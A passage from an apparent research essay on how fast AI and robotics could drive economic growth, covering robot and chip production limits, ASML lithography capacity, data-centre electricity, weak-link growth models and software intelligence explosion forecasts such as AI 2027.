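| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
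| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid robot production kept doubling every six months, companies would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a few hundred robots and most buyers want them for research or marketing. They put more weight on quadrupeds, which do real work in inspection and security. Chinese makers sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges.

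Production of a useful robot can also grow slowly, as it has for robotic arms. Factories were already buying tens of thousands of arms a year in the 1990s, but demand came mainly from car and electronics makers. The doubling times in the table therefore reflect demand for robots, and output could grow much faster if robots became able to do most manual work.

### Sudden jumps in demand

Denain and Rivière looked at past cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. The table gives the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock.

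| Product | Before | After | Increase in the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

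One estimate, based on the cases judged most comparable, is that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Output of quadruped robots would then double every 5 to 8 months, and output of the more established robot types every 10 to 16 months.

In one scenario for humanoid robots, a shock comes at the end of 2027, when companies might be making 200,000 a year. Three years of growth at wartime rates would raise output to 10 to 30 million a year. The upper figure is hard to believe because output would have to grow more than fivefold a year for three years, and even synthetic rubber didn't grow that fast. Multiplying the growth factor gives very high results for a product that was already growing quickly.

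Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than wartime tanks or rubber, so companies would have stronger reasons to expand production. But companies couldn't order car factories to switch to a new product, as a wartime government can.

### Robot factories and their parts

A new robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 months if cost doesn't matter. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, although an American car plant can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months. The Chinese times fit the half-year average lag in Binder's transition model, while Western times are closer to his one-year lag. With the longer lag, electricity output takes about a year and a half longer to double.

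Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take 40,000 construction workers to build the plants and then 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. They base the floor space on a factory owned by Agility, an American robot maker, and assume that it reaches 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. So far it makes only 150 to 500. But the assumed output per square foot is close to that of car plants, so the estimate is reasonable for a mature factory.

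Parts are a tighter limit at first. The next table shows how many robots a year the world's present output of each part could supply if every unit went to robots of that type:

| Part | Humanoids | Quadrupeds |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
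| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | – |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 10 million |

A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger rotation. The humanoid in this estimate needs six planetary reducers for joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about 3 million a year, which gives the limit of 500,000 robots a year. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. The practical limit is lower because other machines need reducers too, and it would be lower still for robots with skilful hands. Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers followed it, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

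Reducer makers can expand, since they work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a demand shock. The larger increase would supply enough reducers for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. But building 5 million a year would also take more of every other part in the table than the world makes now, unless production is higher than the public data suggest. There would be enough cameras, batteries and bearings.

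Combining the limits on factories and parts, Denain and Rivière estimate humanoid output at the end of 2030, three years after the shock:

- 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable.
- 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on time.
- More than 15 million would need things to go unusually well, and probably robots with simple hands.

These figures are lower than the wartime comparisons suggest, because companies would spend much of the first year building factories. The central estimate for quadruped robots is 8 to 15 million a year.

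The study assumes that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. It largely leaves out robots building robots, which Denain and Rivière expect to shorten the timelines after the first few waves of production. Their range therefore applies to the years just before and after robots become capable, when there are still too few robots to do much of the building.

Binder's transition model has more than 20 million robots around its fourth year. If humanoid output grew at a constant rate from 200,000 a year to 7.5 million over three years, companies would have made about 6 million by then. A fourth year of growth at that rate would bring the total to about 20 million, close to Binder's figure, but yearly output would have to reach 25 million, more than a 30-fold increase in reducers could supply. His robot numbers are therefore possible, but somewhat optimistic for an expansion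 run by people.

### Growth of the AI chip stock

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its performance relative to Nvidia's H100. The total was 17.1 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, according to *Hidden AI cost*, a Business Today article on Stanford University's AI Index 2026.

The computing power of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, at the start of the boom. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

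*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 newspaper article by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites an Epoch AI count of about 20 million chips. If the number doubled every nine months, it would reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. Both figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since the number of physical chips grows more slowly than their total computing power.

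The split between more chips and better chips matters for a takeoff with frozen technology, because only the number of chips could then keep growing. For the largest AI supercomputers, Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, reports an even split from a 2025 study by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim. Sales figures show that the split changes a lot with the product cycle:

| | Number of chips | Computing power per chip | Total |
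|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, per year | 1.6× | 1.6× | 2.5× |
| Nvidia and Google chips, third quarter of 2023 to third quarter of 2024 | 2.5× | 1.05× | 2.6× |
| Google chips from Broadcom, second to third quarter of 2026 | 1.65× | 1.2× | 2× |

The second row is the sum of quarterly sales in Epoch AI's database. Nvidia's main product hardly changed that year, and many of the added chips were weaker models, so nearly all the growth came from selling more chips. The last row, from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, covers only three months. If the even split is typical, freezing chip technology would cut growth from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold a year, and the number of chips would double every 18 months.

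Raw computing power understates the recent improvement in AI chips. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the peak 8-bit computing power of the stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold, but its estimated capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Agents work with long documents and histories, so they also need fast memory and fast links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the estimate, reports that Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 on this measure. But in a test with a real model, the GB300 delivered only about half its predicted throughput. The next Nvidia generation should add a factor of about 2.2, so growth in this capacity will probably slow.

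Computing power has also been getting cheaper about as fast as Hanson assumed in 2001. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance a dollar buys has risen 49% a year since 2023, which halves the price of computing power every 21 months. The estimate uses the prices buyers pay, and Epoch AI notes that most of the money goes to Nvidia, whose margins are relatively high. If those margins fell, computing power could get cheaper even if chips didn't improve.

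### Lithography machines

AI companies were able to expand quickly partly because the factories already existed. The 2026 Second Thoughts essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that the industry was making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mainly for video games. Chip factories can easily switch to new designs, so manufacturers moved capacity to AI. Eventually there will be little capacity left to move, and AI chip production will then grow only as fast as manufacturers can add more.

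New capacity depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits on a chip. Only ASML makes them. It shipped 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

ASML (2026) reported in July that it had capacity to build about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase that by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. At 30% growth a year, output doubles every 2.6 years.

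ASML has raised these plans only slightly as demand has grown. In April it expected to ship 60 machines in 2026 and to have capacity for 80 in 2027, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. By October, it expected its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that ASML had started building a second large campus in September and was looking for ways to expand further. Some customers wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030.

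Even the largest buyer may have to wait. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an analyst's estimate that TSMC could get 38 of the 88 machines available in 2027, though it wants about 45.

More money wouldn't quickly remove the shortage of EUV machines. The sales figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* work out to an average of about $270 million per machine. At that price, all 65 machines for 2026 would cost about $18 billion, less than 3% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest that year. Chipmakers could afford many more machines if ASML could make them.

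Making older chips doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Factories print them, and most layers of advanced chips, with deep ultraviolet machines. ASML shipped 131 of the immersion type in 2025, had capacity for about 130 in 2026, and planned to increase output by 30% in 2027.

Chip output can grow somewhat faster than these figures suggest, because machines stay in use for years and ASML sells upgrades that let existing ones print more. If the number of chips grew 30% a year and performance per chip kept improving by 1.6× a year, total computing power would double every year. If chip technology didn't improve, doubling would take 2.6 years.

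### Chip factories and memory

A leading-edge chip factory takes much longer to build than a robot factory. TSMC began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Companies can save time by converting older plants, as TSMC is doing with some of its lines in Taiwan. An analyst quoted by Lapedus expects TSMC's capital spending to rise from $56–60 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2028, an increase of about 30% a year, similar to ASML's planned growth.

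Companies spend money on AI well before the chips it pays for start running. In a March 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculated that the $600 billion that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend that year was enough to rent nearly 50 gigawatts of computing power. Nobody expected that much to start running in 2026, so some of the money was for computing power that would start running in later years.

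In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, names logic chips, memory and power as the main limits. He expects ASML's chipmaking machines to be the tightest constraint by 2030, but expects a memory shortage sooner. Memory makers are already expanding quickly, and Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's sales to them should rise about 75% in 2026. They accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter. Memory makers and logic chipmakers need some of the same kinds of machines, so relieving one shortage can make the other worse.

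Manufacturers must then join the processor and its memory in a single package. This step, called advanced packaging, needs its own specialised plants, so a shortage of them can limit chip output even if processor and memory production grows.

### Electricity for data centres

According to Business Today, AI data centres drew about 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025, about as much as New York State at peak demand. The chips used 11.8 gigawatts, and the rest went to cooling, networking and other equipment.

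Heffernan reports that AI supercomputers have become 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year. If that trend continues and computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, their electricity use will grow almost 1.9-fold a year. After five years, data centres would need 23 times as much power. If they use about 1% of the world's electricity today, they would then need nearly a quarter of the world's current electricity use.

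Patel thinks that power supply won't stop AI from growing in the United States, while 80,000 Hours expects demand to exceed what the construction industry can build after a few more years of yearly doubling. Both could be right, Patel about the next few years and 80,000 Hours about the years after that. Two more years of doubling would bring the total to about 100 gigawatts, and five would bring it to nearly 700. Local opposition could slow construction sooner, since many American communities are already protesting against data centres.

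### Whether chips would prevent yearly doubling

Binder and a commenter disagree about whether more spending can make up for the semiconductor industry's long lead times. The commenter thought a chip shortage was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion but might start to matter by about the fourth doubling.

Binder's figures allow a rough estimate of how many chips full automation would need. He assumes that an eight-chip server replaces 130 workers, or about 16 per chip. At that rate, replacing the American labour force of about 170 million people would take 10 to 11 million chips, fewer than the world already has. The next table extends the estimate to the world's 3.6 billion workers and to cases where AI workers need more computing power. It starts from 20 million H100-equivalents and output of about 18 million a year, the rate implied by 2.5-fold annual growth, and assumes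 that no chips wear out.

| Computing power per AI worker | Chips to replace all workers | Years if output grows 2.5-fold a year | Years if output grows 30% a year | Electricity at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's central figure | 220 million | 2.6 | 5.2 | 380 GW |
| 10 times as much | 2.2 billion | 5.1 | 13 | 3,800 GW |
| 100 times as much | 22 billion | 7.7 | 22 | 38,000 GW |

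If algorithms can make AI workers as efficient as Binder assumes, chips shouldn't delay the start of an industrial explosion much. But if algorithms improve slowly, AI workers could need 10 or 100 times as much computing power. Even at 10 times, replacing all human workers would take more electricity than the world now uses, unless chips became more efficient. The commenter's concern is therefore much more serious in a takeoff where algorithms improve slowly.

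A chip shortage could also appear after full automation, as the economy keeps needing more AI workers. Suppose the economy starts with ten times as many chips as it needs, then doubles every year while its stock of chips grows by only 30% a year. The surplus would last a little over five years. With no surplus, chips would limit growth from the beginning. The commenter's guess of about four doublings is plausible if chip production can't expand faster.

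Binder is probably right that an automated economy could afford to spend several times as much on chip factories. Data centres are such a small part of his fast-growing economy that the extra spending would not slow its growth much. But a cheap part can still stop production if nothing can replace it. An input-output table scales up every industry in fixed proportions, so it can't show whether ASML and its suppliers could double their output on demand.

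Binder could easily settle part of the disagreement by separating leading-edge chip factories and lithography makers from the rest of electronics and giving each its own capital requirements and construction lag. He told the commenter that separating semiconductors should be simple. If yearly doubling remained possible with factories that take three or four years to build, the long lead times alone wouldn't be a serious objection.

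It is harder to find out how quickly the most specialised suppliers could grow. ASML's deliveries in 2027 and 2028 will provide some evidence, because customers already want more machines than it plans to make. If output rises by 60% or more a year, Binder's case becomes much stronger. If growth stays near 30% despite unmet demand, the commenter's case becomes much stronger, though ASML may just be wary of building factories for a boom that could end. Delivery times for the parts that are hardest to make would help show whether caution or a physical limit is holding output back. An automated economy could also add specialists by copying software, which ASML can't do today.

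Another commenter suggested that production of chips from older types of factories might be much easier to scale up than production of chips that need EUV machines. Testing this would require measuring how much more silicon and electricity an AI worker needs on older chips. If it needed only a few times as much, the economy could avoid much of the EUV shortage by building more factories of the older types. If it needed 100 times as much, power stations would probably become the next bottleneck.

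## Models in which some tasks keep growth slow

Shortages of chips and robots would slow a takeoff because machines take time to build. Many economists expect slow growth even if machines become plentiful, because they think people will keep doing some tasks for decades and those tasks will hold back the rest of the economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this view. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth in their model rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075.

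### Tasks as weak links

In the model, production consists of a fixed list of tasks. People or machines can do each task, and within a task either can fully replace the other. Tasks are much worse at replacing one another:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task that machines do in enormous quantities adds almost nothing to the sum. The scarcest tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, then determine total output.

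With weak links, even unlimited automation brings small gains. Suppose a group of tasks earns a share s of national income, and machines suddenly do those tasks in unlimited amounts while everyone else stays in the same job. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. If AI took over half of all paid work, worth a third of GDP, and did unlimited amounts of it, output would rise by just under 20%. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead, the gain would be 2% for software and 50% for half of all paid work.

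An elasticity of 0.3 is lower than the 0.5 to 0.67 used in other models of AI-driven growth. Jones and Tonetti defend it partly with estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, mostly 0.3 to 0.7, which they treat as an upper limit. They also point out that the share of US business income going to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is good evidence that an input loses value when it becomes abundant and other inputs stay scarce. But those computers could do only some tasks, so their history is weak evidence about machines that could also do the rest.

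### How fast machines have taken over tasks

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks for several parts of the US economy, then judge how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. The remaining 19% of tasks now account for 58% of income, as one would expect if they are weak links.

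Combining these shares with productivity data, they find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Companies switch a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as the machines keep improving. They calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes a smaller share of past growth to automation, around half.

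The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If the true pace was half as fast, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti warned in their January draft that these estimates were the weakest part of their results.

### Simulated growth to 2060

For the future, they add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises. Ideas also get harder to find, at the economy-wide rate from Bloom and colleagues. The March draft has two scenarios:

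| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement relative to people's | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | above 6% in 2030, almost 10% in 2040 |
| Strength of feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
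| Long run | 19% a year | infinite income around 2060 |

Φ works like the total loop strength in the network models. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating, and if it is below 1, growth in income per person settles at Φ ÷ (1 − Φ) times population growth, which is 1% a year in this model. So even in the slow scenario growth eventually reaches 19% a year, but it rises so slowly that it is still 2.5% in 2075.

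(Both long-run results assume that the share of human tasks shrinks toward zero. If 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth in either scenario ends up near 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work.)

Jones and Tonetti also give an approximate formula for Φ:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ 3%

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, Φ passes 1 when x is about 1.75%, barely above the 1.7% from ChatGPT's lists, so we can't tell from the data whether growth eventually explodes. In the January draft, which used an elasticity of 0.5, Φ was 1.4 and growth did explode, though a simplified version of the calculation put the explosion 178 years away.

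The two drafts differ much less about the next few decades. In the January draft, income per person in 2060 is 19% higher than it would be with constant growth, and in the March draft it is 13% higher. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a talk from May, has a faster version of the computer scenario in which growth reaches 13% a year. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to the research, growth reaches that rate by 2040.

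### One human task in twenty

Suppose an economy has 20 equally important tasks and one worker on each. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

Y = 20 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₂₀)

Each worker does one unit, so output starts at 1. Suppose machines then do 19 of the 20 tasks in unlimited amounts. The fractions for those tasks fall to zero, and if the last worker still does one unit, output is 20 ÷ 1, or 20. If the 19 displaced workers move to the last task, 20 units of it get done and output rises to 20 ÷ (1/20), or 400.

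Binder also says that production could grow 20-fold if people still had to do one task in 20, but his reasoning is different. He assumes that every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions (an elasticity of substitution of zero) and that displaced workers move to the task that still needs people. With fixed proportions, output wouldn't rise at all if nobody moved.

The next table gives the ceilings for several elasticities. The last three columns show the economy's highest possible average growth rate until machines learn the last task, if everyone moves.

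| Elasticity | Ceiling if nobody moves | Ceiling if everyone moves | Last task takes 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 20× | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 2.1× | 42× | 37% | 12% | 7% |
| 0.3 | 3.6× | 72× | 43% | 14% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 20× | 400× | 60% | 20% | 12% |

Raising the ceiling from 20× to 400× only doubles the possible growth rate, while waiting 50 years instead of 10 for the last task to be automated divides it by five. The ceiling matters more if people can't retrain. At an elasticity of 0.3, a 3.6-fold rise over 30 years is growth of 4% a year.

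A ceiling also has little effect until the economy gets near it. With an elasticity of 0.5, suppose everyone has moved and machine output in the other 19 tasks doubles every year. After five years, total output is 31 times its starting level, compared with 32 if there were no human task. After ten years it is about 290 times, compared with 1,024. If machines learn the last task at that point, the economy is less than two doublings behind. If they need another 20 years, output spends most of that time stuck just below 400. (It would slow down sooner if building machines also required the human task.)

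In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, income follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of them forever. Growth is slow because the remaining tasks take so long to automate. If machines took over a constant 1.7% of the tasks people still do each year, the human share would take 79 years to fall from 19% to 5%. At the computer industry's rate of 4%, it would take 33 years.

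### Whether the last tasks will take decades

Jones and Tonetti give several examples of work that people may keep for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. Only rewiring and perhaps the business deal have much to do with building factories. Binder similarly argues that machines don't need to replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters for industry to keep doubling.

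Bayesian Investor expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, past automation came from machines that each did one job, whereas today's AI systems can apply what they learn from one task to another. Once the remaining shortages are of energy or materials rather than human labour, the elasticity between human and machine tasks no longer matters.

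The disagreement is therefore mostly about robots. Bayesian Investor thinks that robot software needs more computing power and data but no major new ideas, and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. If that is right, slow algorithmic progress would make the last tasks more expensive to automate, but not impossible. The post's evidence is mostly trends on cognitive benchmarks and a few robotics papers, which is weak support for a date as early as 2030.

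Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for assuming that a new idea improves machines at every task they can do. Companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the weak links, the tasks that hold back all the others. Jones himself notes in his slides that weak links earn high returns, which supports this criticism. Such research would shorten the long tail, though by how much depends on whether those tasks are hard or merely neglected.

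Coey also suggests adding digital workers, a stock of AI labour that grows with investment. But machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task they are good enough at. Adding digital workers who can do every task would amount to assuming full automation, which is the point in dispute. His complaint about the data is stronger, because parameters that fit the past 40 years or more may not hold if AI changes how research works, and we cannot tell from the historical record whether it will.

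### Restrepo's model of work after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that algorithms do eventually reach every task. In his model, people or computers can do any kind of work:

work done = human labour + compute ÷ α

Here α is the amount of compute that replaces one worker, and better algorithms lower it. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the point at which α is finite for every kind of work, and he assumes that compute then keeps growing without limit. When computers do all the work that growth depends on, output becomes a sum:

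Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is a constant. As Q grows, H becomes negligible and output grows at the same rate as compute.

If algorithms stop improving after AGI, α stays the same and growth doesn't slow. Less efficient algorithms only delay that growth. If an AI worker needs ten times as much compute, the delay is two and a half years when compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and almost nine years when it grows by 30% a year. But if algorithms stop improving before machines can do some essential task, no amount of compute is enough, and that task limits growth, like the weak links Jones and Tonetti describe.

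Restrepo doesn't explain how fast compute grows. For physical work, he reinterprets Q as a bundle of computing power and energy, and he assumes that computers can control whatever machines they need. His result therefore can't replace estimates of how quickly an economy can build chips, robots and power stations. If chips multiply quickly but robots don't, output in physical industries will grow only as fast as the number of robots.

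In a second version of the model, AI can also do research. Output then grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how much harder ideas get to find. With β at about 3, compute growth of 30% a year gives output growth of 40%. Growth doesn't accelerate, because Restrepo fixes the growth rate of compute in advance. Growth could accelerate if higher output paid for more chips, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

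### Objections that apply after full automation

Jones and Tonetti argue that full automation will take a long time, but in their model growth explodes once machines can do every task. They cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Binder objects that an estimate of this kind essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't describe how a fully automated economy would behave.

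| Argument | Makes full automation late or incomplete? | Slows growth even after machines can do everything? |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks stay human for decades | yes | no |
| Human services become relatively expensive | yes, if people insist on human providers | no, if people accept machines |
| People run out of things they want | no | yes, after enough growth |
| Slow adoption | yes | briefly |
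| Regulation | yes | yes, if governments limit building |
| Resource limits, or machines with diminishing returns | no | yes |

**Services.** A factory worker's output can rise a hundredfold while a music teacher still gives the same number of lessons a day. As wages rise across the economy, lessons become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Suppose people initially spend half their income on goods and half on services that only people provide, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If goods production doubles every year and services stay fixed, GDP initially grows at 35% a year. But goods get so cheap that after five years they account for only 3% of spending, and GDP growth falls to 2%.

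Binder accepts that services will become relatively expensive but replies that this doesn't stop physical production. That is a good answer about how many robots or weapons a country can build but a poor one about how much better off people are. GDP would also grow faster than in the example if the economy invested heavily, because GDP includes new factories and power stations as well as consumer goods.

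Restrepo doubts that all human services limit growth. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and design. An economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, and the value of that work doesn't rise without limit. He also thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch in medicine or therapy, because few parents would turn down far better care for a sick child just because a machine provided it. This argument is persuasive for medicine, where results matter most, but less so for live music or childcare.

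**Demand.** Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Binder replies that most people still want much more than they have. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new luxuries such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. But a tenfold increase is only about 3.3 doublings. Growth would continue after that only if people wanted new things, or if owners and governments kept building for profit or military strength.

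Demand for goods also depends on whether people can pay for them. Total wages in Restrepo's model never fall below their level before AGI, but nearly all the additional income goes to the owners of compute. The poorer half of the world could buy a wealthy American's lifestyle only if they owned some of the machines or governments shared the proceeds.

Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still arriving more than 20 years after the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge. Binder replies that generative AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did, and that employing an AI worker is more like hiring a skilled person than building a railway. Binder's argument is convincing for desk work, but robots still have to be built and installed, so physical industries would probably adopt AI more slowly. In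 Epoch AI's GATE simulation, friction in adopting AI slowed growth mainly before full automation.

**Regulation.** Governments could also ban robots or limit where companies build. Binder thinks such rules would slow the boom, but that governments would find it very hard to stop. If one American state banned robots, factories would move to neighbouring states, and if the United States gave up robots, China could gain a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from building or importing the technology.

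Suppose only a country with 1% of the world economy allowed full automation. Its automated industry would start at a hundredth of the size possible in a worldwide boom, a delay of almost eight years if it grew 60% a year. The country would also need to import or make the machines, and advanced chips require lithography machines from ASML. A few governments acting together could therefore restrict chips much more easily than Binder's argument about robots implies, at least until someone else learned to make those machines or to run AI workers cheaply on older chips.

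## Timelines compared with those of software-driven models

A software intelligence explosion would need no new chip factories or lithography machines, at least at first, because better algorithms would let existing chips run more AI researchers. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of this kind, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by one of the forecast's co-authors. In Binder's model of the physical transition, by contrast, electricity output takes about four years to double after machines can do every job.

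### How the software loop speeds up

Each time AI researchers double the efficiency of their software, twice as many of them can work on the next doubling, but that doubling is also harder. Whether the next doubling takes more or less time depends on the return to software research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 1.2, each takes 11% less time than the one before, provided that researchers never duplicate each other's work. If r is 0.4, each takes almost three times as long as the last.

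Most published estimates are close to the dividing line. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.9 from language models. His own estimate is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over research tasks quickly enough to keep the tasks left to people from holding back the rest. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as a probability. He expects that the efficiency condition is more likely to fail. His model leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments.

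The speed of research at the start matters as much as r. The next table shows how much algorithms would improve in the first year after AI takes over research, measured in years of progress at the earlier pace, which is assumed to be 3× a year.

| Return to research (r) | Research starts at the old speed | Starts 3 times as fast | Starts 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
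| 0.83 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.4 | infinite after 7 months |
| 3.6 | 2.0 | infinite after 5 months | infinite after 6 or 7 weeks |

An infinite result only means that the software would reach some ceiling first. With r at 1.2 and no jump in speed, the first year would look almost normal.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran a fuller simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They concluded that a software explosion would probably fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, but probably not more than ten. Replying to comments on the post, one of them accepted that the ceiling on software efficiency is far more uncertain than the simulation assumed. A wider range for that ceiling would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

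Slow algorithmic progress weakens the software feedback loop. Tadepalli measures r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4× a year, so algorithms have to improve by at least 2.4× a year for r to reach 1. If they improve by only 1.5×, r is about 0.5. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress produce a software explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth do. If algorithms improve slowly, takeoff therefore very likely has to come from chips and robots.

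### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

The takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, begins with a superhuman coder. This AI would help an AI company as much as having 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from there to each later milestone, then shortened those times according to how much AI would speed up research. They held compute fixed. Each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together would take about 3.3 times as long as the first.

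AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, is slower and less certain. It has three stages:

1. AI learns to do all of a company's coding. The model dates this by extending the trend in how long a coding task AI can complete, as measured by the nonprofit METR.
2. AI catches up with the best human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
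3. AI researchers improve their successors until they reach superintelligence or run out of steam. Superintelligence here means being ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

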